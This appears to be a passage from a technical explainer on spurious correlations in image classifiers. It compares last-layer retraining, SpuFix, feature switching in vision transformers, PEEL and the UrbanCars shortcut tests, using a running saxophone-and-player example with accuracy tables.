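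Their repair is therefore to train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which all groups are equally common, keeping the rest of the network fixed. A penalty encourages the new layer to give no weight to units it doesn't need, and they average the weights learned from ten random balanced subsets. For the saxophone, this should lower the weight of a unit that responds to people. It would help less with a unit that responds to both brass tubes and arms, since the new layer can't reduce the influence of one without the other.

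| Method on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Worst-group training | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |

Both methods lower average accuracy by three to four points. The two teams' results for ordinary training differ by 11 points on the worst group, so the 1.5-point difference between the methods is weak evidence that either is better. On the celebrity faces, training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%.

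Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on Xiao and colleagues' images with swapped backgrounds. This significantly improved accuracy on new images of the same kind and on objects pasted onto paintings, so the benefit wasn't limited to photographic backgrounds. But both kinds of test image contain cut-out objects, and the gain was small on ImageNet-R, where the main change isn't in the background.

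### Switching off a spurious feature

Neuhaus and colleagues change a trained classifier without retraining any of it. Their method, SpuFix, starts from the components they had marked as spurious and subtracts whatever these add to a class score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

$S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$, and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is again the contribution of component $l$. If the feeder adds 3 points to the "hummingbird" score, the correction removes them, but if the feeder lowers the score, the correction leaves it unchanged.

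The method can repair a different network without anyone inspecting that network by hand. For each spurious component, it finds the pattern in the new network's activations that varies most closely with that component across the training images of the class, then removes the pattern's positive contribution.

In the adversarially trained network that the features came from, SpuFix raised the score on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763. Another adversarially trained network gained almost as much. More accurate networks gained much less: ConvNeXt-L went from 0.803 to 0.819, and VOLO-D5 from 0.882 to 0.907. SpuFix did not change the ImageNet accuracy of these networks, but it left most of the problem in place. Its components came from one older kind of network and may not match the features of newer ones well.

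*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* presents a way for a person to find a spurious feature inside the network that needs repair. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer. For one image, they estimated which features in the last layer contributed most to the class score, then which features in the layer before contributed most to those, and so on back to the start. They kept only three features per layer so that a person could read the result. For a freight car, the main contributors to a late "freight car" feature were graffiti, a container and wheels, and the researchers switched off the graffiti feature.

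They repeated this for seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features and compared the result with SpuFix:

| Vision transformer | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious-feature score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature per class switched off | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

These correlations occur naturally in ImageNet, and both methods ran on the same network. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers have often developed these methods in isolation and rarely compared similar ones, which makes such comparisons useful. Switching off one feature, found from a single image per class, did almost as well as SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class. However, switching off a feature inside the network can also affect other classes. A graffiti feature probably matters to few of them, but a feature for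 people might help the network recognise clothing and scuba divers.

### Someone has to name the context

To form groups, a person must decide that players matter and then mark which images contain them, though the labels can be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their test on celebrity faces without labels for men and women, instead grouping the images by lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues' face annotations might serve as rough labels for players in ImageNet.

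Some methods guess each image's group, for example by treating the images that a first network gets wrong as exceptions. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all of these methods still use images with group labels to choose their settings.

No method can remove this need completely because, as Alavi notes, the training data alone may not settle which feature will remain reliable.

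Alavi's own method, PEEL, reduces the work by looking for context in the network's mistakes. One program describes the images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it gets right with high confidence. Another turns the differences between these descriptions into guesses about context, such as "a musician is missing". The method then edits images to test each guess, and retrains the network on the edits that change its scores. When the benchmarks' own exact edits were available, PEEL beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and one other benchmark. With generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than it had with exact edits. PEEL also needs mistakes to learn from, and a collection with hardly any images of saxophones on their own would supply few of them.

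### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

A concert photograph may contain a player, a stage and a microphone, but Waterbirds tests only one kind of context. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests two at once with a constructed collection called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it. The network has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. City cars usually appear in a scene such as an alley with an object such as a stop sign, and country cars on a country road with an animal such as a cow. Each kind of context matches the car in 95% of the training images, so neither matches in only 0.25%.

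Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when the background, an accompanying object, or both were unusual. They found that many repair methods reduced reliance on one kind of context but increased it on the other. They also identified both kinds of context as shortcuts in natural images, such as those in ImageNet's volleyball class.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet unrelated to the scene. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the factories that sell them. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

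A version trained on images with altered textures, which should make a network rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. With 50 validation images per class, the difference between versions is only six photographs, which is weak evidence that reliance on one shortcut grows as reliance on another shrinks. Across all classes, the watermark caused a smaller drop in this version, 17.3 points instead of 26.7.

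In Alavi's explanation, the other shortcut doesn't have to grow. For example, a hypothetical classifier adds up points and answers "saxophone" when the total is above zero. The instrument adds 2 points. A player adds 1 point if present and subtracts 1 if absent, and a stage adds or subtracts 2.5 in the same way.

| Photograph of a saxophone | Original total | Player's weight removed | Stage's weight removed |
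|---|---|---|---|
| Player, stage | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| No player, stage | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Player, no stage | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| No player, no stage | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing the player's weight makes the classifier miss the saxophone in a photograph of someone playing in a kitchen, which it previously classified correctly. The stage's weight is unchanged, but the player's weight no longer makes up for the missing stage. Even so, the lowest total rises from −1.5 to −0.5. Removing only the stage's weight gets all four photographs right, because the instrument outweighs the player. In Alavi's model, it is therefore best to remove the strongest context first, and it isn't necessary to remove all the context.

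In his simulations of this simplified model, the rule correctly predicted whether a group's accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. The rule assumes that the contributions add together. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, the class scores were indeed close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Other networks may combine features in more complicated ways. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for handling several shortcuts at once in transformers, says that the effects of their interactions are still unknown.

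### Small and hidden objects

Sometimes the context is the best evidence in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues saw this with "puck" and "balance beam". Cropping the test images often leaves the object outside the frame, so a network can give the expected answer only by recognising a hockey game or a gymnast. SpuFix lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained network from 57.4% to 56.8%, partly because of such images. They regard the drop as a good sign, which is fair when the puck isn't in the picture. But if the puck is visible and only a few pixels wide, the hockey game is legitimate evidence, and removing its influence is a loss.

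In the worked example, ignoring players adds more errors when saxophones are harder to see. If the saxophones are so small that the shape detector fires on only half of them, ignoring players raises the number of errors from 699 to 995, an increase of 296 compared with 216 before. With the better detector from earlier, which fires on 90% of saxophones and 0.001% of other images, a classifier makes about 101 errors whether or not it uses players.
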